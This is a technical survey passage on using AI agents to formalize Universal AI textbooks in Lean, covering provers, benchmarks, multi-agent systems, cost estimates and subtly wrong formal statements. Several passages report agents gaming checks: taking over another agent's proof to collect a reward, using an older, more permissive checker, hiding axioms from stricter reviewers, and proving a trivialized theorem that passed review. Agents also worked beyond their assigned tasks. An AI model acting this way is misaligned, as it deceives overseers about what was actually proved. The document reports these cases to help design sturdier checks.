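| Convergence on every random sequence | Lean | Proved for a predictor that selects one hypothesis at a time; fails for universal mixtures |
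| Exact agreement between $M$ and universal mixtures | None known | Missing |
| Definition of AIXI and its value functions | None known | Missing |
| Pareto optimality and the self-optimizing theorem | None known | Missing |
| Computability levels of AIXI | None known | Missing |
| Optimality of AIXItl | None known | Missing; Lean has machines with limited resources |

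## How AI provers work and what controlled tests show

An AI prover takes a formal statement and searches for a proof that the kernel accepts. The strongest provers of 2024 and 2025 were systems that companies had built or trained specifically for formal mathematics. By late 2026, general-purpose models that also write ordinary software were proving more theorems than these specialized systems, often at lower cost.

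### Learning from the proof checker

A language model learns some Lean from the code in its training data, then improves through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at the same theorem, Lean checks each one, and training makes the steps in the accepted proofs more likely. A model that succeeds in 1 attempt out of 16 might succeed in 4 out of 16 after some training, and it can then prove theorems it couldn't prove before. No human has to grade the attempts, and a plausible but wrong argument earns no reward. The model learns nothing from a theorem it never proves, so the training problems have to range from easy to hard.

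Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) learned in this way from millions of statements that another model had translated into Lean. For the hardest competition problems, it spent days training on variations of each problem. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Mistranslations did little harm in training, because a provable statement is useful practice even if it differs from the original, but they would be failures in a textbook project, which has to formalize the book's own statements.

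### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Long proofs are hard to find in one piece, so many provers start with a plan. In Lean, a plan can be a proof whose steps are still placeholders:

```lean
theorem plan (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a ≤ b) (h2 : b < c) :
    a < c + 1 := by
  have step1 : a < c := sorry
  have step2 : c < c + 1 := sorry
  exact Nat.lt_trans step1 step2
```

Lean accepts this file, which confirms that the two steps together imply the theorem. The prover can then work on each step separately. Here it would replace the first `sorry` with `Nat.lt_of_le_of_lt h1 h2` and the second with `Nat.lt_add_one c`.

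In DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), a large general model wrote such plans and a smaller prover filled the gaps. The completed proofs became training data. ByteDance's Seed-Prover (2025) saved the lemmas it had proved and reused them in later attempts. Harmonic's Aristotle combined lemmas with a search over individual proof steps, and it reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) reports that Harmonic described Aristotle as the first AI system to verify all its solutions formally.

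When Lean checks a plan, it checks only the reasoning that connects the lemmas, so a plan can pass even if it depends on a false lemma. The 1997 textbook's proof about random sequences depended on one.

### A general model in a loop

The newer approach is to develop a proof like a piece of software. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a simple version, in which a general-purpose model edits a Lean file containing the statement to be proved. After every edit, Lean compiles the file and returns the errors and whatever remains to be proved. The model can also search Mathlib and test proof fragments.

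For example, one form of Solomonoff's bound needs the inequality $1 - z \le -\ln z$. An agent could search Mathlib for theorems about logarithms and find `Real.log_le_sub_one_of_pos`, which is the same inequality rearranged. If the agent left out the assumption that $z$ is positive, Lean would list that as unfinished, and the agent could add it in the next edit.

When the model submits the file, a separate checker compares it with the original statement and rejects placeholders and extra axioms. After a rejection, or when the conversation grows too long, the model summarizes what it has proved and which approaches failed, then continues from the summary and the current file. This repeats until the checker accepts a proof or the money runs out. One successful run took 95 hours, and the longest accepted proof had 7,124 lines.

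Earlier agents needed more supervision. An engineer at Galois, a software verification company, found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could finish many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager".

Moalla and colleagues compared their loop with published results of specialized systems:

| Test | Specialized system | h1 |
|---|---|---|
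| 100 research conjectures with known solutions | AlphaProof: 50; a later Google DeepMind agent: 66 | 78 |
| FATE-X: 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of PhD exams | Leanstral 1.5: 34 | 90 |
| FormalQualBench: 23 graduate-level theorems | MerLean: 10 | 14 |
| PutnamBench: 672 undergraduate competition problems | Goedel-Architect, best of four runs: 597 | 670 |

The h1 scores were obtained with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or GPT-5.5 for PutnamBench, so part of the gain comes from newer models. Results are closer when the systems use the same model. With the same inexpensive DeepSeek model, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems with one run per problem, while Goedel-Architect, which assigns separate agents to the lemmas of a plan, solved 597 with four. When both used Claude Opus 4.7, h1 solved 9 of the 23 graduate theorems and MerLean solved 10.

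Reaching AlphaProof's level now costs far less. The DeepSeek model matched AlphaProof's 50 research conjectures with a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several systems that solve all 672 PutnamBench problems, so the benchmark no longer separates the best systems.

Specialized search still occasionally does better. AlphaProof Nexus, which develops many proof sketches in parallel and calls AlphaProof, solved an open Erdős problem on which all sixteen h1 attempts timed out. On five other Erdős problems, h1 succeeded more often than AlphaProof Nexus with the same underlying model, at less than half the cost.

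The design of a simple loop still affects how many problems it solves. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems. Another simple loop, AxProverBase, solved only 18, partly because it rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. In 42% of its failed compilations, the file imported a part of the library that Lean couldn't load. Results also depended on how often the model had to summarize the conversation. On FATE-X, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 39 problems when it summarized after every turn, 65 when it summarized every ten turns and 52 when it summarized every 200.

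### Theorems that need new foundations

Competition problems mostly use notions that Mathlib already has, whereas the UAI textbooks need many that it lacks. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) is a closer test. It uses 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, chosen to exclude results already in Mathlib. Human experts wrote the formal statements and the definitions needed to state them. The AI agents had to supply the proofs, along with any further definitions and lemmas, for at most $200 per theorem. Two independent checkers had to accept the result.

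| Model | All 341 tasks | Probability and statistics (32) | Theory of computation (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 32 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 29 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 28 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 28 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 28 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 26 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 26 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 25 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 23 | 4 |

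The middle column combines three sources. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 82% of all tasks, including 66 that no other model solved. The two subject columns fit the earlier ranking of UAI's theorems, in which results that need only probability are easier than those that need explicit programs. But eight tasks are very few, and Arnal and colleagues found little sign that models specialize by field. Difficulty depended more on how much missing theory an agent had to build.

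In Astra's accepted solutions, 94% of the code that the proofs relied on was in supporting definitions and lemmas, and 73% of the solutions introduced new definitions. The median solution needed 300 lines and the longest 2,640. The individual parts of Catt and Norrish's HOL4 development are similar in length, though line counts from different proof assistants are only roughly comparable.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of 230 single-proof tasks with the full loop, but only 6 when it had to write each proof in one response, without tools. On a smaller set of 72 tasks, removing the dedicated Mathlib search engine made no difference, since the agent could still search the files directly. Removing both ways of running Lean cut its score from about 43 to 4.

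Access to the textbook's proof barely helped overall. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with it and 200 without, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without. Arnal and colleagues attribute the small difference to how much mathematics the models already know. The proof was decisive in some cases, though. For example, Opus 5 proved a standard theorem on elliptic curves only when it could follow the book's sequence of lemmas. Access to the text might help more with the books on UAI, because many of their constructions appear in only a few papers.

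Some models also stop too early. If an agent reported failure before using a tenth of its budget, the software prompted it to keep working. Gemini 3.7 Flash found 41 of its 179 proofs after such a prompt, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 39 of its 180. Opus 5 gained no proofs from these prompts.

### Teams of agents

A whole textbook is too large for one agent with one file. Rammal and colleagues ran AutoformBot, a system that divides the work among many agents, on 26 books. To measure which parts of the system matter, they used a short book, Richard Stanley's *Algebraic Combinatorics*, with 39 target statements. Unlike the tests above, this one required the agents to write the formal statements as well as the proofs, and other language models graded the results.

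The first comparison changed only the model. With one worker per task and 1.2 billion tokens, weighted roughly by price, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of the targets and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%. Rammal and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model writes Lean, but the surrounding software may also have suited Claude better. In tests by Moalla and colleagues with the same budget, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase but better in h1, so a comparison inside a single system can't separate the strength of a model from how well the system suits it.

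The second comparison removed one source of feedback at a time. The feedback comes from an orchestrator, which plans the tasks and revises the plan as work proceeds; a supervisor, which sends completed targets for grading and orders repairs; and a trace analyzer, which studies failed attempts and writes advice that the next worker must read. These runs used Opus 4.6, three workers per task and half as many tokens (600 million), so their scores are not directly comparable with the 92%.

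| System | Targets completed |
|---|---|
| All components | 77% |
| No orchestrator after the initial plan | 64% |
| No trace analyzer | 57% |
| No supervisor | 51% |

The version with a fixed plan led until about 100 million tokens, then got stuck on the difficult targets. Without the trace analyzer, workers repeated one another's mistakes. Each of the 39 targets is worth about 2.6 percentage points, so the gap between the bottom two rows is only two or three targets and might not recur in another run.

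The third comparison tested one, three and five workers racing on each task. After four hours, teams of three or five workers had completed between 62% and 68% of the targets, while a single worker had completed 44%. Larger teams also did better at low token budgets, so the speedup did not come only from extra computation.

The success of h1's simple loop does not necessarily contradict these results, because the tasks differ. Moalla and colleagues point out that h1 works on one file, while a textbook needs someone or something to manage dependencies between files. Rammal and colleagues also did not compare AutoformBot with a single capable agent that could choose how to organize the work. Removing a component from a system designed around it shows that the system needs the component, but a different system might not.

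Agents also fail at organization in *Vero* (2026), a test with 43 multi-module Lean software projects. Agents must write both the programs and the proofs that the programs work. The strongest agent meets over 80% of the individual specifications, but it doesn't build the lemma libraries that the deeper specifications require or keep whole projects consistent. A UAI project would face the same difficulty because its results on prediction, complexity and action all rely on the same few definitions.

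### Machine-checked results of late 2026

The most impressive results of the autumn came from companies' internal models and far larger budgets. In September, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib. Humans gave only occasional high-level guidance. Of these results, it is the closest to formalizing a textbook, because mathematicians already had a proof, and the agents had to rebuild the theory behind it and prove about 30,300 intermediate theorems that fit together.

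Other projects found new proofs. Also in September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that about 10,000 agents worked in parallel and that the result was checked in Lean. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT repeated the computer check.

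In early December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing counterexamples. The conjecture said that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously deformed into the standard sphere can also be matched to it smoothly. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* that the Lean proof confirms that a counterexample exists, but by a different route from the accompanying papers. The Lean proof does not cover the papers' further claims, such as the existence of infinitely many different smooth structures.

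Proofs about software have also scaled up. In October, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs, into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points could not crash under stated conditions, and the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proofs. The guarantees apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux.

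These results strongly suggest that AI can handle the length and intricacy of UAI's proofs. The coding theorem and symmetry of information both have textbook proofs and are small compared with the theory behind Fermat's Last Theorem. Proving the optimality of AIXItl requires a proof system inside Lean, but even that seems achievable with enough work.

### The missing step: writing the statement

The famous theorems have short statements. Mathlib already defines the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, so an expert can check the statement without reading 17 million lines of proof. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that this check is still necessary after Lean accepts the proof. In October, for example, Moalla and colleagues' prover disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture with a short argument, because the statement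 lacked a hypothesis.

Most tests of provers avoid this problem by supplying the statement, as *LeanFlow* (2026) observes. In AutoformBench, experts also supplied the definitions. The median statement that Astra proved depends on only 22 lines of these definitions, beyond what Mathlib provides. A theorem about AIXI would depend on a longer chain of definitions, from machines and semimeasures through mixtures and environments to values and policies, and a textbook project would have to choose each one.

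The experts also corrected the mathematics. In Francis Bach's *Learning with Submodular Functions*, a formula for the smallest value of a function $F$ on the subsets of a set is missing two factors of 1/2. For a one-element set with $F = 0$ on the empty set and $F = -1$ on the full set, the smallest value is −1, but the printed formula gives −2. Arnal and colleagues put the corrected formula in their test, so the agents didn't have to find the error. In the UAI literature, the agents would have to find such errors themselves, including the false lemma about computable functions and the definition of universality that no machine satisfies.

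Recent models are much better at translating statements than those of a year earlier. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 227 statements from university textbooks in analysis, topology and algebra. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced an acceptable translation for 21%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and most of the rejections were the judge's errors.

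Among the older models, skill at proving did not carry over to translation. Two models trained specifically to write Lean proofs produced acceptable statements only 5% to 6% of the time, well below general models of the same period. They often tried to prove the theorem or wrote code that didn't compile, even though the instructions asked only for a statement. The newest models got their high scores in subjects whose basic definitions are mostly in Mathlib, and each translation only had to work on its own. A textbook project also needs definitions that work together across hundreds of statements.

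*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes how a team formalized a logic textbook with AI agents. The team began with a plan of all the definitions and how they depend on one another, but experts still spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

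## Whole textbooks formalized by AI agents

AI agents have already formalized a work much longer than the three UAI textbooks combined. On 4 November 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, an online reference on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages, compared with a little over 1,600 for the UAI books. Earlier runs were smaller, but some of their developers published completion rates and token counts, which can be used to estimate what a UAI project would cost.

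### The newest runs

Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of about 16 million lines, written by groups of agents that translated and proved theorems in parallel. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company imposed a loose hierarchy but let the agents find their own tasks. Axiom Math also trained its own models for mathematics, and at first had a Lean expert on its staff teach the agents good taste.

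The Stacks Project suits this kind of work unusually well because its editors require a proof for every theorem, state every assumption, and link each step to the earlier results it uses. The agents therefore started with a record of how results across the whole subject depend on each other, which the UAI books lack.

Human review has not kept up with the agents. Axiom Math divides the library into code that a person has compared with the source and code that still needs this review. Lean has checked every proof in both parts. Volunteers can formalize the remaining exercises, examples and remarks. A UAI project could easily end up in the same position, with all its proofs accepted long before anyone has read all its statements.

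Individual mathematicians can now do similar work on a smaller scale. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes taking about 36 hours to formalize a 145-page research paper that Armstrong had co-written. The result has 270,000 lines of Lean. The agents ran on ordinary $200-a-month subscriptions.

*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, gives basic prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that relies only on itself and Mathlib. In early 2026 the three mathematicians still had to set up special workflows, but by November they considered these largely unnecessary. The UAI books are roughly two to six times that page limit and rely on many results from elsewhere.

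### Earlier runs and their yields

In the winter of 2025–26, Josef Urban set a single coding agent to formalize the 241 pages of general topology in James Munkres's textbook (*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban 2026). He used Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant, so the models had probably seen few examples of its language. Whenever the agent stopped, a script sent it the same short instruction, which happened between 1,000 and 2,000 times. Urban occasionally stepped in, for example to make the agent finish a particular theorem. In two weeks it wrote about 130,000 lines for about $100, half the price of a monthly subscription. Urban's measurements suggest that the same usage would have cost much more at the per-token prices developers pay.

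Kaliszyk (2026) reports in *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs* that the book's general topology took a few more months to finish. Kaliszyk, Urban and others then repeated the experiment in Isabelle, with ChatGPT 5.2 writing the statements and Claude Opus 4.6 writing the proofs. With occasional human guidance, the models covered the same material in 19 active days and 78,277 lines. More than 90% of the formalization was new to Isabelle's library, so the method does not depend on one proof assistant or on a library that already contains the material.

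M2F, a system by Zichen Wang and colleagues, translates all the statements in a text, then fills in the proofs in parallel. Rammal and colleagues put its output at 40,000 lines for a 300-page introduction to analysis. This is weaker evidence that agents could formalize UAI, because Mathlib already covers much of that analysis. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) adds that people had to review every theorem statement.

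Gloeckle and colleagues used about 30,000 agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 to formalize a whole graduate textbook, Darij Grinberg's *An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics*. The book has more than 500 pages, and Mathlib contained little of its material. The agents completed all 340 target statements in a week, writing 130,000 lines of Lean. The researchers adjusted the agents' instructions a few times and spot-checked important statements, but they deliberately did not help with the proofs.

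The run cost about $100,000, or roughly $200 a page and $300 a target. This is an estimate because the logs did not record how much of the text qualified for a discount. An agent sends its conversation back to the model at every step, and providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already processed. Without this discount, the run would have cost $430,000.

Rammal and colleagues' library, ATLAS, provides the broadest evidence because it covers 26 books. Agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on each book for about a week. People sent them at most a few messages of general advice a day, and none for some books. The agents completed 2,855 of 4,007 targets (71%) in 484,000 lines but did not finish any book. The completion rate ranged from 40% for a course on representations of Lie groups to 99% for real analysis. Rammal and colleagues stopped each run when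 further successes began to require much more computation. The remaining targets often needed theory that neither Mathlib nor the book developed.

Rammal and colleagues counted a result toward the 71% only if language models gave it at least 3 out of 5 on each of three criteria: faithfulness to the book, integrity of the proof and quality of the code. Human experts reviewed the formalization of one book, Stanley's 49-page text on combinatorics. They found most of it solid but rejected two results that depended on axioms the agents had added. This is consistent with the language models' total of 37 out of 39, but the book is short and had one of the highest completion rates.

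A theorem could also count as complete if it used an earlier target whose own proof was missing. This rule is sensible for most purposes, since otherwise one missing proof could make a whole chapter count as incomplete. But in a UAI book, nearly every theorem about $M$ depends on the existence of a universal semimeasure. If the agents failed to prove that result, the score would fall by only one target, even though most of the theory of prediction would depend on an unproved claim.

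### How the agents divide the work

Most of these systems use the same methods as programmers collaborating on large software. In Gloeckle and colleagues' system, an agent called a sketcher receives a chapter and writes its definitions and statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. For a chapter on universal prediction, the sketcher would define monotone machines and semimeasures, and state that $M$ dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. A prover agent then tries to replace a `sorry` with a proof. If a lemma is missing or a statement looks wrong, the prover can fix the problem itself or add it to a shared list, from which maintainer agents take tasks.

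Each agent works on its own copy of the project. Before its changes can enter the shared version, one reviewer agent compares the mathematics with the book, another checks the quality of the code, and Lean has to compile the whole project.

Maintainers used 54% of all tokens, provers 30% and the two kinds of reviewer 6%, so maintenance took more computation than the initial attempts at proofs. Fewer than one agent in eight produced work that entered the shared version. Agents working in parallel sometimes defined the same object more than once, and others did work outside their task. For example, the textbook mentions a formula for counting domino tilings without proving it, and agents began to build the theory behind it even though their instructions told them to leave cited results alone.

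AutoformBot, the system behind ATLAS, relies more on planning. Its orchestrator records which statements depend on which. Each task covers at most one statement or one repair, and a worker can start it only when everything it depends on is ready. Reviewers must compare the Lean code with the book, not with the worker's description of it, and reject any assumption that is not in the book. Workers used 76% of the tokens, reviewers 7% and the orchestrator 4%.

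The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem also depended on a good shared plan. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes early attempts in which the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements with plain-language descriptions, so that agents can find and reuse them. They produced about six billion output tokens, more than ten times as many as in the combinatorics run.

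Some decisions, such as how Lean will represent each concept, have to come before any code. The plan in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* specifies these representations for the logic textbook from the previous section. The book proves theorems about formulas, so formulas must be data that a theorem can refer to. Formal proofs must likewise be data when formalizing AIXItl, which searches through them. If the agents used ordinary Lean proofs instead, they could not define the search program and would have to rebuild the chapter.

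A project also needs rules for changing statements. In Armstrong's setup, the orchestrator freezes the most important ones so that a worker can't weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. But a frozen statement may be wrong because the book is wrong, as with the definition of universality that no machine satisfies. *PAF*, an open-source system for translating books into Lean, sends such problems back from the prover to a reviewer. It also keeps a list of suspected errors in the book, each with its location, an explanation and a suggested correction. For UAI, such a list might be one of the project's most useful products.

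Corrections create more reviewing work. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which describes the formalization of a probability textbook, treats the review of a statement as out of date if the source passage, the statement or a relevant helper has changed. If a UAI project changed its definition of "computable" to make the false lemma in Leike and Hutter's paper true, someone would have to re-review every statement that uses the word.

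Kaliszyk, Urban and Chad Brown tried a market instead of a central plan. Four agents earned tokens by proving theorems from the second part of Munkres's book. They could pay to reserve a theorem, and could offer rewards for lemmas they needed. By a rough comparison, output rose from 7,000 lines a day with one agent to 39,000 with four. The agents also exploited the rules. One replaced another's nearly finished proof of 3,716 lines and collected the reward, and one found an older version of the proof checker that was more permissive. Such projects should therefore keep the final check out of the agents' reach.

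### A first estimate for the UAI books

At Gloeckle and colleagues' rate of $200 a page, formalizing Hutter's 2005 book would cost about $56,000, the 2024 textbook $103,000, and Li and Vitányi's $167,000, before any savings from material the books share.

The estimate assumes that a page of UAI is as hard to formalize as a page of combinatorics, that every page contains mathematics, that the agents start with only Mathlib, and that they use a model with the ability and price of Claude Opus 4.5. It excludes exercises, results the book cites without proof, and the wages of everyone who runs or checks the project.

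The token counts for ATLAS provide a rough check. Rammal and colleagues weight each kind of token by its typical price, so that one unit costs as much as one ordinary input token. The totals for the combinatorics run imply a price of $5 per million input tokens. Applying that price to ATLAS gives the following costs:

| Source | Pages | Targets completed | Cost | Cost per page | Cost per completed target |
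|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of Computation | 250 | 84 of 118 | $17,900 | $72 | $213 |
| Theory of Probability | 175 | 84 of 100 | $16,000 | $91 | $191 |
| All 26 ATLAS books | 4,091 | 2,855 of 4,007 | $916,000 | $224 | $321 |
| Combinatorics textbook | 500 | 340 of 340 | $100,000 | $200 | $294 |

The average cost per page for ATLAS is close to the combinatorics rate, but the two runs are not independent, because overlapping teams carried them out with similar models. *Theory of Computation* and *Theory of Probability*, the two ATLAS books closest to UAI in subject, were much cheaper, at about $80 a page, but the agents left 50 of the two books' 218 targets unfinished.

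At the same number of targets per page, a 300-page UAI book would have about 154 targets. The agents would complete about 119 for $24,000 and leave 35 unfinished, probably including the hardest. The $60,000 estimate allows about $1,000 more for each of these, five times the average cost of the rest. That might be enough for Levin's coding theorem. The optimality of AIXItl could cost much more, because the agents would first have to build a whole proof system. Arnal and colleagues found that success depends more on building such missing foundations than on the field of mathematics.

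Neither comparison book closely matches UAI. One is mainly about machines and the other about probability, whereas UAI combines the two in semimeasures that a program can only approximate from below. None of the 26 books is about agents acting in an unknown environment. The agents also failed to complete 34 targets in *Theory of Computation*. If most of those required constructing one machine that simulates another, a UAI run with the same model would probably do worse, because UAI's foundations depend on such constructions.

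### Why the cost could be higher

Gloeckle and colleagues chose their textbook partly because it has complete proofs, needs few outside results and builds directly on what Mathlib provides. The UAI books are harder in these respects because they leave some arguments as exercises, take results from algorithmic information theory and other fields, and use many objects that Mathlib lacks.

The ATLAS rules allow agents to assume a result as an axiom if the book does not prove it. A formalization of a UAI book could therefore get a high score while assuming the coding theorem. To prove everything from Lean's usual axioms, the agents would also have to formalize parts of other books, and a price per page does not include that cost.

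Urban's run shows how much work a small gap can create. In section 35, Munkres proves the Tietze extension theorem, which extends a continuous function from part of a space to the whole. The proof builds the function as an infinite sum and needs facts about convergence that the book covers only in section 43. The agent tried to follow the book's order, so it wrote out the first twelve terms of the sum one at a time instead of proving the general step. In almost four hours the proof grew from 865 to 5,408 lines, most of them useless, before the agent switched to building the missing theory.

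The cost per page varies widely within ATLAS. At the same token price, functional analysis cost $16 a page and representations of Lie groups cost $1,400, with only 40% of its targets completed. At the higher rate, 300 pages would cost more than $400,000. UAI is unlikely to be that expensive, since its objects are mostly strings, programs and sums, but with a range this wide, the average is a poor guide to the cost of one book. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) tests a coding agent on another subject largely missing from Mathlib and notes that most earlier results concern mathematics that Mathlib already represents well.

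### Why the cost could be lower

The combinatorics run wasted a lot of computation. About half of its input tokens went to agents that never finished because the system restarted. Other agents worked on unrequested exercises and cited theorems. Gloeckle and colleagues believe that better organization could cut the cost of using the same model by a factor of three to ten, from $60,000 to between $6,000 and $20,000. ATLAS offers only limited support for this. AutoformBot added the dependency tracking that the earlier system lacked, but the average cost per page was about the same, although the mix of books was different.

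Armstrong's formalization of his 145-page paper is stronger evidence that newer models have lowered the cost. At $200 a page, it would have cost $29,000, whereas two of the subscriptions he recommends cost $400 a month. At Armstrong's pace, 300 pages would take about three days. Subscription prices may be well below the real cost of the computation, and Armstrong knew the paper better than anyone running a UAI project is likely to know all three books. Still, others have had similar results. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

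Besides Mathlib, a UAI project could build on Milovanov's Lean library, which already covers much of the foundation for prediction but nothing about agents. The library follows a different textbook, so someone would have to prove that its definitions agree with Hutter's or find where they differ. Rammal and colleagues expect that reconciling the conventions of different sources will still require people.

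By the end of 2026, formalizing the theorems that a 300-page UAI book proves in full will therefore probably cost less than $60,000. It could cost more if the formalization also proves every result the book cites.

As computation gets cheaper, expert time becomes a larger share of the total cost. If a UAI book needed six person-months of expert work, as the logic textbook did, this would add $60,000 at an assumed $10,000 per person-month. Cheaper proofs would not lower this cost much, because experts would spend most of their time choosing definitions and comparing the formal statements with the book.

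## How a checked theorem can say the wrong thing

A wrong formal statement can be hard to spot. Like the dominance of $M$, the invariance theorem becomes trivial if its constant may depend on the string. The theorem limits how many bits any machine $V$ can save compared with a universal machine $U$. In Lean it could look like this, with `K U x` for the complexity of the string `x` on machine `U`:

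```lean
theorem invariance (U V : PrefixMachine) (hU : Universal U) :
    ∃ c : Nat, ∀ x : List Bool, K U x ≤ K V x + c := by
  sorry
```

The symbol `∃` means "there is" and `∀` means "for every", so a single constant `c` must work for all strings. To replace the `sorry`, a prover has to use `hU` to turn programs for $V$ into programs for $U$. Swapping the two quantifiers makes this unnecessary:

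```lean
theorem invariance (U V : PrefixMachine) (hU : Universal U) :
    ∀ x : List Bool, ∃ c : Nat, K U x ≤ K V x + c := by
  intro x
  exact ⟨K U x, Nat.le_add_left (K U x) (K V x)⟩
```

Lean accepts this version. The proof takes `K U x` as the constant for `x` and never uses `hU`, so the statement holds for any two machines. Suppose $U$ is not universal and its programs must contain their output in full, while $V$ has short programs for runs of zeros. The shortest program for a million zeros might be 1,000,040 bits long on $U$ and 40 bits long on $V$. The swapped theorem allows a constant of 1,000,040 for that string and a larger one for a longer run, so it puts no limit on how much complexity depends on the machine.

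The kernel has made no mistake here. Kernels can contain errors, but that risk is much smaller. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes an independent checker for Lean and a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. The work uncovered one bug that threatened Lean's soundness, which Carneiro reports has been fixed. A second checker protects against such bugs, but it would also accept the swapped theorem.

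### Assumptions that contain the conclusion

A system can also avoid a hard proof by building the result into a definition. In Lean, a structure bundles an object with properties that it must have. The structure below bundles a prior with its most important theorem:

```lean
structure UniversalPrior where
  M : List Bool → ℝ
  dominates : ∀ ν, LSCSemimeasure ν →
    ∃ c : ℝ, 0 < c ∧ ∀ x, c * ν x ≤ M x
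```

`LSCSemimeasure` stands for "lower semicomputable semimeasure". A proof of dominance now only has to cite the field `dominates`, which assumes it. This is a reasonable start, since Solomonoff's convergence theorem needs only dominance, but the project must eventually construct a `UniversalPrior`. Until it does, its theorems about universal priors could all be vacuous, because nothing shows that a `UniversalPrior` exists. Theorems that assume `hU` above are likewise vacuous if no machine satisfies the definition of `Universal`.

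*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from its system for formalizing research papers. A remark in an optimization paper uses a general condition about convergence to conclude that a certain trajectory converges. The system's theorem instead assumed the condition and concluded the same condition, and its proof was just `id`, the function that returns its input. The statement no longer mentioned the trajectory, but the system's automatic reviewer approved it.

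Rammal and colleagues forbid six patterns of this kind in the instructions to their agents. The agents may not hide theorems in structures, replace a statement with `True`, write a theorem as a definition so that it needs no proof, prove only a weaker numerical consequence, substitute simpler objects for the textbook's, or leave a `sorry` in a helper lemma. When reviewers became stricter, the agents hid axioms in subtler ways.

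Replacing "all computable environments" with an arbitrary class makes AIXI simpler to formalize, and Pareto optimality still holds because it is true for every countable class. But if the class contains only one environment, the mixture is just that environment, and the supposedly universal agent has nothing to learn. A theorem called `aixi_self_optimizing` could also be correct for every class in which some policy succeeds in all environments, yet not apply to AIXI, because its own class has no such policy.

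Simplifying the environment is just as risky. A system that allows only environments that never end could prove in a few lines that the iterative and recursive values are equal, even though they differ for AIXI's actual mixture.

### Values for meaningless expressions

A function in Lean returns a value for every input of the right type. Mathlib therefore assigns a value, usually 0, to many expressions that textbooks leave undefined. This is harmless if a theorem's assumptions exclude these cases, but textbooks often don't state such assumptions.

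| Expression | Value in Lean | Possible effect on UAI |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent sum of real numbers | 0 | Without discounting, earning 1 in every cycle is worth 0, less than earning 1 once |
| Logarithm of 0 | 0 | A predictor that gave the actual data probability 0 gets the best possible score instead of the worst |
| Minimum of an empty set of natural numbers | 0 | A string that a machine cannot print has complexity 0 on it instead of infinity |
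| 1/2 as natural numbers | 0 | Every term in Kraft's sum is 0, except for an empty program, so the inequality holds for any code |

Division by zero also gives 0. So after a history to which a mixture assigns probability 0, the predicted probabilities of both next symbols are 0, and every action has the same value.

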